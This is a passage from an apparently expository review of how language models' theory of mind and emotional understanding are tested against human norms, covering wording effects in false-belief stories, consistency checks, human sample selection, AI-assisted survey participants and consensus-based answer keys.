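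Trott's team found that people and models were both more likely to give the object's original location when the passage described what John "thinks" than when it described where he looks. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. But whether John saw the object move affected people's answers much more than any model's. The statistics of language could therefore explain why people react to "thinks", but, at least as learned by models of this size, they don't seem enough to explain how well people track what John knows.

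Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 versions and found that the word "thinks" raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true ones. The table shows the share of correct answers for OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, at four sizes before any fine-tuning.

| Parameters | False belief, "looks" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "looks" | True belief, "thinks" |
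|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter version would score 94% on a test with only false beliefs and the word "thinks", more than people typically score on these passages. But with the same wording, it scores 19% when John has watched the object move. Its average over the two conditions is 56%, barely better than guessing.

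A likely reason is that people say "John thinks the book is in the box" mostly when they doubt it or know it's false. If they knew it was true, they would say that he knows. A model that has learned this will tend to name a place where the object isn't. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven's team computed the difference between the model's internal activity on the two wordings, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed other stories. Adding it raised accuracy on false belief stories without "thinks", and subtracting it raised accuracy on true belief stories.

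Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which may prevent such mistakes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models more robust, while Kouwenhoven's team found that training for reasoning made models even more sensitive to the wording. The two results may be compatible, because Kouwenhoven's team measured which word a model would produce next and gave it no chance to reason first. A comparison with people should use models the way people use them, which now usually includes reasoning.

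### Consistency within one model

Researchers can also look for theory of mind without comparing a model with people, by checking whether the model's own answers are consistent with each other. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested GPT-4o in November 2024 on two scenarios with the same structure. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains and likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. In the other, he is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about their genres.

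A sensible prediction is that Jason will open the nearby box unless he expects it to contain only fruit he dislikes and expects something better in the basket. This exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, or 15%. GPT-4o's predictions matched this rule better than simpler ones, such as always choosing the box. This rule was also the best match in the film scenario, though the match was weaker.

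If the model applied one set of principles to both scenarios, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other. For predictions of Jason's choices, the correlation between scenarios was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred what Jason believed from his choice, the correlation was 0.78, but when it inferred what he liked, the correlation was 0.18. Within each scenario, its inferences about his mental states also often didn't match its predictions of his choices. For example, a consistent model that infers from Jason's choice that he likes oranges should also predict that choice when told that he likes oranges.

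The correlation of 0.48 is compatible with fairly consistent answers. If GPT-4o gave only all-or-nothing predictions and predicted the less convenient option 15% of the time in each scenario, its answers would have matched in 87% of cases, compared with about 75% by chance. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared GPT-4o with near-perfect consistency rather than with how consistent people are. People might also treat a walk across a room differently from a wait of an hour and a half. The very low correlation for what Jason likes is harder to discount, but it comes from one model that is now two years old.

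### Do tasks go together in models?

In people, scores on different tests of theory of mind correlate only weakly, whereas models' scores on very different tests tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73.

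Two theory of mind tests could correlate strongly across models just because larger models do better at everything. To show that the tests measure a common ability, researchers also need to show that they correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other things, a check that *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls discriminant analysis. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies this logic to theory of mind and the understanding of indirect language. It tests whether a model's score on one predicts its score on the other better than general language ability does, and reports evidence that the two are linked.

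*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) found no such link between two theory of mind tasks in models that process images. One task involved taking another person's perspective, and the other involved reading intentions into moving triangles. The rank correlation between measures from the two tasks was −0.19, but the study tested only nine models, so this result is compatible with a wide range of true correlations.

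In the broadest comparison so far, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models from 23 families. The tasks cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and metacognition (here, judging how likely one's own answers are to be right). For each task, the researchers compared the models with people from an earlier study. The social tasks were Strachan's false belief stories and Jones's recursive mindreading task.

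| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False belief stories, correct | 98% | 77% |
| True belief stories, correct | 99% | 89% |
| Check questions on the belief stories, correct | 67% | 30% |
| Repeating nine digits forwards, correct | 33% | 75% |
| Repeating three digits backwards, correct | 96% | 61% |
| False alarms when matching a letter to the one two places earlier | 7% | 33% |
| Extra errors when a word conflicts with the colour to be named | 5 points | 37 points |
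| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 57% |

Models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors. In the letter-matching task, both were more likely to report a false match for a letter that had appeared at nearly the right position than for other letters. But the models also reported many false matches for the other letters. Even models that passed a basic check on the task did this. In the colour-naming task, the larger models came much closer to people.

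The confidence tasks show that a model's answers may not show what it has learned. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The probabilities they assigned to their answers were a much better guide in the 41 models where the researchers could compare the two measures (76%, compared with 57% for stated confidence). In another task, test takers bet on their answers, and 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. One of them, Gemma3 27B, was right 87% of the time but always bet low.

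Hou's team also measured each model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of models were over one standard deviation away. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of people would be that far from the average. Larger models were not consistently closer to the human average. Because the measure depends on how much people vary, a model can look human-like on a task such as recursive mindreading partly because people's scores on it vary so much.

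The researchers then checked whether labels such as "working memory" and "social reasoning" describe real groupings of abilities in models. If they do, a model's scores on some tasks in a group should help predict its scores on the others, beyond what its general performance predicts. Adding these scores reduced the prediction error by 3%, with a margin of error from −6% to 6%. About 15% of the 600,600 possible groupings with the same group sizes did at least as well. Simulations suggest that groupings as strong as those in one human sample would usually have stood out more clearly.

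This is a reason to be careful with the labels, but it doesn't show that models lack such abilities or that people's abilities are organised differently. In the human sample with the most tasks, tasks in the same group went together more than they did in models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 13 tasks involved theory of mind. The researchers also changed many of the tasks for models, for instance by keeping the words they had to remember in view, and didn't test people on the new versions. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to the format.

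### Test items in training data

A model may have seen the test before. Strachan's team wrote new stories to guard against this, and Kouwenhoven's team checked that the 192 passages were absent from OLMo's training data. These precautions rule out memorised answers, but a model could still have learned the general plot. A story in which one character leaves and another moves an object nearly always ends with the first character looking for it in the wrong place. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that exposure to similar tasks during training can let models game such tests.

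OLMo had never seen the passages, but it scored 19% on true beliefs with "thinks", which is what we would expect from a model that has learned how these stories usually go. The matched stories in which the character sees the move revealed this, and new stories with the standard plot would not have.

Harder tests may contain other clues that give away the answers. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) compared datasets checked only on people with datasets also checked on language models. Models did not outperform people on any dataset in the second group. The paper concludes that datasets on which models do very well are easier, probably because they contain patterns that let models answer without the intended reasoning. But checking items on models can bias a test against them if the test's makers remove items that models get right. Removing those items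 makes the test fairer only if the models got them right for the wrong reasons.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Most of these tests measure whether the test-taker can tell what a character thinks or will do. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability literal theory of mind and distinguishes it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a player needs literal theory of mind to predict rock and functional theory of mind to respond with paper.

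In rock-paper-scissors, we can usually assume that a person who predicts their opponent will play rock will play paper, because we expect people to reason consistently. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for current models. They found that a model can predict a partner's behavior well without adapting to it well, and vice versa, even when the partner is very simple. If they are right, a score on a prediction test supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model.

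GPT-4.1's results in the inspection game fit this argument. It caught up with people only after being told to predict the employer's move, so it could evidently make useful predictions but hadn't been using them. One instruction fixed the problem, which suggests that the gap between predicting and adapting may sometimes be easy to close.

### Does human-like processing matter?

A reasonable reply is that many users don't need a model to think like a person, just as they don't need a calculator to multiply like a schoolchild. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that models may also succeed at social tasks without the kind of theory of mind we would expect them to be using. Despite its doubts about GPT-4o, Muchovej's team allows that future models could keep getting better at social tasks without ever having theory of mind.

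This reply is convincing for situations like those already tested. It may even make sense for practical tests to include the added demands that complicate scientific ones. If a model doesn't understand transparency and therefore misjudges what Sam believes, it has still made a mistake about her. Hu and colleagues accept that developers may want the strictest standard where a mistake could hurt someone.

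The difficulty is predicting how a model will behave in new situations. We trust a calculator with numbers nobody has tried because we know how it works. Muchovej and colleagues argue that knowing a model had theory of mind would give us similar confidence in its judgments about unfamiliar social situations. Without that knowledge, developers have to test the situations they care about directly, and written tests may be a poor substitute. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had improved on fixed theory of mind benchmarks did not always do better in live interactions with people.

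## Which people should a model be compared with?

Even if a test worked the same way in models and people, whether a model scored above "human level" would depend on which people took it. In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), for example, test takers pick the best response to somebody's problem. The six models that Schlegel and colleagues tested averaged 78%, 3.7 standard deviations above the average of the Australian students in the original validation study. On a bell curve, about one student in 10,000 would do as well. But the models averaged only 0.6 standard deviations above the 90 people whom Schlegel's team tested online, and about a quarter of such people would outscore them.

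### How much of the gap is due to the sample?

The online participants took an 18-item short form, while the models took all 44 items, so the 0.6 figure is only a rough guide. Results from the other four tests suggest that switching samples usually matters much less.

| Test | Original sample (SD) | Models' lead | Online sample (SD) | Models' lead | Same form for both samples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
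| STEM | 52% (7) | 3.7 | 69% (14) | 0.6 | No |
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | 60% (13) | 1.4 | 63% (13) | 1.2 | No |
| Emotion knowledge | 67% (18) | 1.0 | 68% (14) | 1.2 | Yes |
| Regulating one's own emotions | 56% (11) | 2.7 | 54% (12) | 2.7 | Yes |
| Managing other people's emotions | 45% (18) | 1.7 | 54% (15) | 1.4 | Yes |

On these four tests, the lead changes by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the shift on the STEM probably comes from something other than the choice of people, and the most likely candidate is the scoring. In *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests?*, MacCann describes a key based on the choices of 11 experts, in which each answer earns the share of experts who picked it. An answer picked by seven of the 11 earns 0.64 of a point, so someone who always agrees with the majority can still score far below 100%.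 Schlegel's team, however, gave the models a full point for each correct answer.

The students' results fit this proportional key much better than right-or-wrong marking. MacCann reports an alpha of 0.68 for them. If the 44 items had been marked right or wrong, an alpha that high with a standard deviation of 7 points would mean that about nine in ten students passed the typical item or about nine in ten failed it. That is hard to believe when the students averaged 52%. The lead of 3.7 is therefore probably a difference between scores on two different scales. For comparison, *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* describes a 20-item German version with right-or-wrong marking, on which people averaged 63%.

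The lead of 0.6 standard deviations is probably a little too small, because chance affects scores on 18 items more than scores on 44. The short form had an alpha of only 0.48. By the standard formula, lengthening it to 44 items would raise its reliability to about 0.69 and reduce the standard deviation from 14 points to about 12. If the full test is equally hard, the models' lead over the online sample would be about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a good result but far from a one-in-10,000 score.

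The proportion of women in the online sample also affects the comparison. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, found that women outscored men on the STEM by 0.80 standard deviations in one group of students and 0.44 in another. In Schlegel's online sample, 68 of the 90 people were women. If the larger gap held in that sample, the models would score about 0.5 standard deviations above the average woman and 1.3 above the average man, which is roughly the 69th percentile of women and the 90th of men.

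### Who is left out

Researchers also shape the norm by deciding whom to exclude. Strachan and colleagues recruited native English speakers with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. Schlegel's team did not ask about diagnoses, so the human norm comes from a somewhat different population in each study.

Clinicians have a good reason to build norms from healthy people, because including people with an illness makes their scores part of the norm and the illness harder to detect. Suppose healthy people in their eighties average 24 on a test, with a standard deviation of 2, while a fifth of the age group has dementia and averages 19, with a standard deviation of 3. A cut-off at the 5th percentile of the healthy group is about 20.7 and detects 72% of the people with dementia. If the sample includes everyone, the 5th percentile drops to about 17, and a cut-off there detects only 25%.

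A claim about AI and "humans" covers people with depression or dyslexia, so a sample that excludes them is incomplete. How much their absence matters depends on the claim. Suppose that a fifth of adults have a history that would exclude them, and that they average half a standard deviation below everyone else. Leaving them out raises the average by only 0.1 standard deviations, which hardly affects a claim that a model beats the average person. But they make up about 42% of the adults who score more than two standard deviations below everyone else's average. Their absence therefore matters much more for a claim that a model scores lower than almost any person, because the sample is missing many of the people who might score as low.

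The language requirement is probably the more important restriction. It makes sense for a test that depends on nuances of English, but it excludes the many people who use English every day as a second language from the comparison. Strachan's team recorded no other demographic information, so nobody can tell how far the sample differs from the population or correct for the difference. Data on schooling, for example, would have let other researchers check whether graduates were overrepresented and, if so, give their scores less weight.

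Some proposals exclude people by education. Burnell and colleagues require at least an upper secondary education because they want to know how systems will cope with situations that call for knowledge people usually gain through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* counts theory of mind among the abilities of its "well-educated adult". An education requirement is reasonable for a test of mathematics but harder to defend for social cognition. People who left school early still have to work out what their friends and employers want. They may score lower on written tests partly because of their vocabulary. Excluding them makes the norm more demanding without making it a better measure of social understanding.

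### Participants who ask a chatbot

A participant who pastes the questions into a chatbot adds a model's score to the human sample. Strachan's team excluded 13 people, under 1% of its participants, partly for apparent AI use, but it could not directly see what people did in other windows.

The best evidence on how often online participants use AI to help with studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, the platform that Strachan and Schlegel both used, with records of the studies those workers had completed. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it to help with a study at least once, but they did so in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Five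 percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see use of other AI services, which about three quarters of these people used more than once a month. On the other hand, selecting weekly ChatGPT users raises the estimate. People also get help with multiple-choice tests. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and about half involved knowledge or cognitive performance, such as reading comprehension. People were more likely to get help with longer studies, which is a concern for anyone giving a whole battery of tests.

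Other studies suggest that the problem varies greatly with the platform and the task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, though the researchers could not confirm individual cases. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study without bot protection in which, even on Prolific, an alarming number of answers appeared to be machine-written.

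Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that, among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, these agents made up 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% of those elsewhere. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect agents, depending on the platform. Some of the online failures must be false alarms, since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, but false alarms can't account for a rate of 41%.

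Participants who use a model to answer the test could lower that model's percentile. Suppose a model scores 1.5 standard deviations above the human average, which puts it at the 93rd percentile, and half of the participants who use it score higher than it does. If 1% of the sample uses the model, it stays at the 93rd percentile. At 8% it falls to the 90th, and at 84% it falls to the 57th, because most of the sample's answers then come from the model itself.

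The bias could also go in the opposite direction. The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct versus 91%), perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Careless people may be the bigger problem. In the study of ten platforms, differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance did.

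Careless participants can make a model's lead over people look larger in points but smaller in standard deviations. Suppose attentive people average 27 on the Eyes Test with a standard deviation of 3.6, and a model scores 32. If a tenth of the sample clicks at random and averages 9, the overall average falls to 25.2 and the standard deviation rises to about 6.4. The model's lead then grows from 5 points to 6.8 but shrinks from 1.4 standard deviations to 1.1. Removing random clickers is clearly right, but a check that is too strict will also remove people who tried and found the test hard.

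Researchers can reduce these problems by avoiding Mechanical Turk, recording when participants copy and paste, and asking them not to use AI. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 people without that request and none of 50 with it, but these numbers are too small to show that the request worked. Testing part of the sample in person would be the most convincing check. If the supervised and online groups score about the same, the online data are probably usable.

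### What to report about the people

Readers can judge a norm only if they know whose scores it is based on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks for the participants' results, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If a developer has no human comparison, the standard asks it to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

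Developers don't yet do this consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and finds noticeable gaps.

Most of these requirements would work for social cognition with little change. Qualifications matter less for a faux pas test than for a test of laboratory skills, so researchers should instead report participants' age, schooling, first language, country and gender. They should also say whether they excluded people with particular diagnoses, and give the human scores before and after all exclusions. When a team drops nearly half of its participants, as Jones's team did on the false belief task, readers need to know how much that changed the human score.

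### Matching the people to the claim

The right sample depends on the purpose of the comparison. To claim that a model understands others better than "people" do, researchers need a sample that represents the population, including people who read slowly or have a diagnosis. Even a perfectly representative national sample supports a claim only about that country, because countries differed so much on the faux pas test.

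A counselling tool is most naturally compared with trained counsellors, since it may outscore the average adult and still be much worse than the counsellor it is supposed to replace. The counsellors in the sample should not be the ones who wrote the scoring key, because they would be scored against their own answers. This is a risk with the STEM, whose expert panels included psychologists, therapists and life coaches. If the tool is meant for people who would otherwise get no counselling, its makers might also compare it with an untrained friend, but outscoring the friend wouldn't justify advertising it as equal to a counsellor.

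For a consumer product, the best reference group is often the people it serves. If an assistant that helps employees interpret messages from their colleagues reads those messages less accurately than a typical user does, most users would be better off trusting their own judgement, however high the assistant ranks among adults in general. The assistant could also be useful to people who have recently moved to the country but useless to those who grew up there, so an average over all users could hide the benefit to newcomers.

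Where mistakes do serious harm, developers should use a fixed standard rather than a norm. If people overlook one in ten messages that hint at self-harm and a model overlooks one in twenty, the model misses half as many as people do, but it still misses 500 out of 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who wrote those messages, which a percentile doesn't measure.

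Strict standards also require long tests. A system that misses 1% of hints would still get 300 in a row right about 5% of the time, so showing with reasonable confidence that the true miss rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 hints without a mistake. The hinting task has only ten stories, far too few for a perfect score to show this.

### Why compare models with people at all?

Some researchers, including Sühr's team, would stop giving models human tests. Comparing two models or finding out whether a product works doesn't require a human norm. Burnell and colleagues favour human baselines, but they consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the tasks it will perform once deployed, and they don't regard cognitive tests as a substitute. A developer can also look for a reference group that makes its model look good.

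These are strong reasons not to base a deployment decision on a percentile, but weaker reasons to stop collecting human data. Without that data, we can't tell whether a model has failed a question that everyone else passes or a bad question. Ullman's altered stories looked like questions any adult would pass until people took them. Fixed standards also need to be checked against human data, because it would be a mistake to require 99% accuracy on questions that careful adults answer correctly only 80% of the time, at least before finding out why they disagree with the key.

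Comparing models with people also remains useful in practice, because a company considering giving a model work that a person now does needs to know how well that person does it. Researchers could choose a reference group that makes the model look good, but they can limit this risk by naming the group, and their reason for choosing it, before they see the model's scores.

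## Who decides the right answer when people disagree?

After researchers choose the people for a comparison, they must decide which answers earn points. Suppose a colleague replies "Fine" to a long, friendly email, and 60% of readers think she is annoyed, 30% that she is busy and 10% that she is content. A test maker could accept only "annoyed", give partial credit for "busy", accept whatever the colleague says she felt, or drop the question. The same answer from a model can score well under one of these rules and badly under another.

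### Keys from logic, theory and experts

The false belief task has the safest answer key, because the story determines the answer and a minority answer is nearly always a mistake. In the faux pas test, the stories only suggest that the speaker didn't know the fact that made the remark hurtful, so GPT-4 could lose points for saying that the story left this open.

The scoring key for the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) is based on Roseman's appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people judge their situation. *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* lists seven dimensions of judgement, such as certainty and whether an event fits the person's motives, which combine to produce 17 emotions. In the item where an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, the theory presumably makes relief the right answer.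 A test taker who answers "joy" would then get no credit, even if many people in Alfonso's place would feel joy.

Under a theory-based key, people don't lose points just for being outnumbered, but they do if their emotions don't follow the theory, and those people could be a minority, a whole culture or most of the sample. Theories also differ. According to *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, another emotion test relies on a different appraisal theory, whose dimensions only partly overlap with Roseman's. A model that has read the relevant theory may score higher without understanding Alfonso any better.

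Experts wrote the answer key for the STEM, the test of managing emotions. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* gives an item in which Juno suspects that his company is failing and his job is at risk. The answer scored as best is to find out what is happening and discuss his worries with his family. Someone who grew up where people keep such worries from their families might reasonably choose differently.

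The best response can also depend on what a person wants. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an employee who suppresses their anger when a supervisor criticises them. This is sensible if the employee wants to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but less so if they want to protect their self-esteem. If the question doesn't state the goal, the experts have to assume one.

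Experts can at least discuss such problems before settling on a key. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) now uses this approach, as its makers explain in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025). Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the research, marked the possible answers to 159 items, and discussed their disagreements. They later discarded six items. This makes the remaining key easier to defend, but a test that drops every item on which experts disagree can't show how well anyone handles ambiguous situations.

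### Keys from majority agreement

The original MSCEIT used consensus to decide the right answers. Its makers first argued that emotional expressions had evolved, so the general public's answers could serve as the answer key. Critics replied that such a key might fail to identify people who were unusually good at understanding emotions, and the makers switched to a consensus of experts.

In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell (2006) distinguish two main versions of consensus scoring. Mode scoring gives one point for the most popular answer and nothing for the others. Proportion scoring gives each answer the share of people who chose it, so if 60% chose "annoyed", 30% "busy" and 10% "content", those answers earn 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

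Proportion scoring makes sense when clinicians are looking for unusual answers. *What Is Going On?* describes a cartoon in which someone is about to drink from a punchbowl with a frog in it. Of the healthy controls, 80% said the person would feel disgust and 6% said surprise, so these answers earned 80 and 6 points. A low score means that few healthy people gave that answer, not that the answer is wrong.

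Mode scoring works against smaller groups. Suppose that in one country 60% of readers choose "annoyed" for the email, 30% choose "busy" and 10% choose a third answer, while in another country 30% choose "annoyed", 60% choose "busy" and 10% choose the third. If four fifths of the norm sample come from the first country, "annoyed" is the most common answer overall, with 54%. People from the first country then average 0.60 on the item and people from the second average 0.30. If four fifths came from the second country instead, the two averages would swap, even though nobody had changed their answer. For the same reason, a norm sample with many more women than men can lower men's scores.

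Proportion scoring narrows the gap in this example to 0.44 against 0.39. Barchard and Russell show that it doesn't systematically penalise smaller groups, except when groups disagree almost completely. Giving every group its own key would remove the problem, but it would mean assuming that all groups are equally good at the task.

The developers of the Eyes Test proposed the target words for its answer key, and *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* reports that five of eight judges had to agree on a word for it to count as correct. For a brain-imaging study, *Neural Univariate Activity and Multivariate Pattern in the Posterior Superior Temporal Sulcus*, researchers translated the test into Chinese and changed the key wherever more than half of the students they tested chose a word that the original key counted as wrong. The new key is fairer for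 testing whether someone reads faces as their compatriots do. But either key may reward a misreading of what the people in the photographs were expressing, if the students or judges it was based on shared that misreading.

A consensus key can also penalise unusually perceptive people. Suppose most people misread six of the 36 photographs, such as by taking a nervous smile for a happy one. Someone who reads every face correctly scores 30, while someone who always gives the popular answer scores 36. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may be especially good at giving the popular answer. A model that outscores people on such a test agrees with the majority more reliably than they do, but it isn't necessarily more perceptive.

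The usual defence of consensus scoring is that ordinary people make the same judgements as experts but disagree more among themselves, so a large group's most common answer should match the experts'. Fiori and colleagues found support for this among 729 people in Belgium who took the original MSCEIT. Subscale scores under the public's key and the experts' key correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, but the correlation was negative or close to zero for 12 of the 141 items. The high correlations could also mean that the items are too easy for expertise to matter.

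Other results from the same study are less favourable. On most items, the people most likely to choose the experts' answer were not those with the highest estimated ability. Those estimates were based on the same answer key, so this shows that the key is inconsistent, not that the ablest people were right. In the section on perceiving emotions, test takers rate how strongly an emotion is present. On 43 of its 50 items, the most common rating was "not at all present". A test taker who never detected any emotion would match the most common answer on 86% of these items, while someone who noticed a trace of fear could lose credit for it.

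A more elaborate method, cultural consensus theory, estimates how much each person knows and weights their answers accordingly. This reduces the influence of careless participants, but because the method judges knowledge by comparing a person's answers with the group's, it may do the same to someone who sees what everyone else has missed.

### How often people agree with benchmark labels

AI benchmarks usually have one correct answer, or label, per question. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked how often people agree with these labels. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 judgements from 117 people recruited online. Participants answered using sliders from 0 to 100. For most yes-or-no questions, the researchers counted an answer as agreeing with the label if it fell on the same side of 50 as the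 label. Where each option had its own slider, they took the highest-rated option as the person's answer.

| Benchmark | Agreement with label | Expected from guessing | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 50% | 10 |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 82% | 50% | 9.5 |
| Irony | 73% | 50% | 9 |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% | 50% | 7 |
| Dark humour | 73% | 50% | 22 |
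| Moral permissibility | 72% | 50% | 11 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 68% | 33% | 6 |
| Ambiguous social stories | 53% | 25% | 4 |
| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 45% | 33% | 11 |

The average across the nine benchmarks was 69.7%. The paper describes the 45% for supportive remarks as below chance, which assumes that guessing would be right half the time. There were three possible answers (supportive, neutral and unsupportive), so a third is a more accurate figure for chance.

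Some labels look plainly wrong. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. In other cases, people were split. Some were sure that "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" was ironic, and others were sure it wasn't.

The 30% disagreement therefore combines bad labels, real differences of interpretation and participants' mistakes. Mistakes probably matter more on BigToM, where the story often makes clear what a character believes. The sliders may also have exaggerated disagreement, because a person who set one at 49 counted as disagreeing with a person who set it at 51.

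### A limit on accuracy

Disagreement limits how high a test taker can score, and the limit depends on how the label came about. If it came from one reader of the email, picked at random, a second random reader will agree with it only

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

of the time. The best strategy is to answer "annoyed" every time, which matches the label 60% of the time. No test taker can do better on average without knowing who wrote the label. If the label is the majority's answer instead, individual readers average 60%, and a test taker who always says "annoyed" gets full marks.

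With either label, a model that always gives the most popular answer outscores the average person, even if it has no more knowledge of the colleague than they do. This could explain part of models' lead on tests with consensus keys.

Using the colleague's own account as the answer key would avoid this, provided she knows how she felt and reports it honestly. But the email may not contain enough information to tell how she felt. If 60% of people who send such a reply are annoyed, the best possible long-run score for anyone who sees only the reply is 60%.

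Mistakes in the answer key also limit how high a test taker can score by answering correctly. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 97% must have matched many of the wrong labels, perhaps because it saw them in training or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

### Scoring a model against all the answers

Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole distribution of human answers. They distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also show similar errors, doubts and disagreements. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

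$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's share. For a model that always says "annoyed", the distance from the readers is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.6-1| + |0.3-0| + |0.1-0|\right) = 0.4.$$

This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change for it to match people. The table compares test takers under each scoring method.

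| Test taker | Mode scoring | Proportion scoring | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "annoyed" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Splits 60/30/10, as people do | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The test taker with the best score under either consensus key is further from the human distribution than one who guesses at random.

The distance between a model's split of answers and people's is hard to estimate from a few people. Even a model with exactly the right split would, on average, be 0.07 away from a random sample of 50 readers and 0.26 away from a sample of four. Ying's team collected only about four judgements per item on the ambiguous stories, which is enough to show that people disagree but too few to score a model against their split.

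A model can also match the split of human answers on every question without answering the way people do. Suppose half of readers are cynics who say "annoyed" about two emails, and the other half say "busy" about both. A model that picks an answer at random for each email matches the 50/50 split on each. But half of its runs give "annoyed" for one email and "busy" for the other, which no person did, so its distance from people on the pair of emails is 0.5.

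*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this approach, covers mostly opinions, choices and moral dilemmas rather than social cognition. It combined 20 datasets and tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people had answered. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than predicting an even split between the options. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

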